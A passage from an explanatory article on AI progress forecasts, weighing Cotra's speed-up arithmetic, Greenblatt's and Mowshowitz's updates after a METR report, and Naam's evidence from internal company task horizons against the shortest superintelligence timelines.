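1. Better methods are only one source of progress, and more training compute is another. If compute grows as before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much AI contributed.
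2. Researchers need experiments to find better methods. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling it takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep going at the new pace. She guesses that they now need about ten times.

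Her result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the calculation starts from METR's estimate and assumes an equal split between labour and experiments, so it shows that the two figures are compatible without confirming either. Forecasts depend on how large the speed-up really is. If AI already speeds up researchers tenfold, further gains could come quickly, and Cotra says that simply extending such compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation fails if the true speed-up is much smaller, or if computing power for experiments becomes the main limit.

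Greenblatt's forecasts show how a careful person can react too little. By May 2026 he had found that he was underestimating AI at programming tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put time horizons on such tasks at around 20 times those on METR's suite, while he had expected four times. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary, reports that he doubled his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to about 30%. Even so, he expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. After METR's report he said that he had been seriously wrong, and called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

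Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. Epoch's public trend showed no slowdown by September 2026, but the prediction extends through 2027.

Mowshowitz argues that anyone who revised their views a lot in November had ignored earlier evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their progress for months, and Anthropic had published its own estimate of the speed-up six weeks before METR's report. But outsiders had good reason to discount these claims, because the companies benefit from appearing to lead and programmers had misjudged their own speed before. METR's judgement deserved more weight than the companies' claims, but less than a report that included its evidence.

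In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also worries about overreaction. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while AI Futures calls it likely. The gap in probability may be small even though the headlines sound very different. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone will arrive either in 2027 or in 2030 or later. If she raises her probability for 2027 by only ten percentage points, from 45% to 55%, her median moves from 2030 or later to 2027. Probabilities for particular years are therefore more informative than a single median.

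Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or a government is overthrown. But even in the AI safety community, most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

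The best evidence against the shortest forecasts comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds that the tasks it completes there are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

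Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied. In the spring, Redwood Research thought that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap wasn't growing rapidly. Naam thinks the gap is now widening every month. His measure is closer than any benchmark to what the AI Futures authors are forecasting, because a company won't dismiss its researchers until AI can do all their work, including the untidy, loosely defined parts, and not just the tasks a computer can mark.
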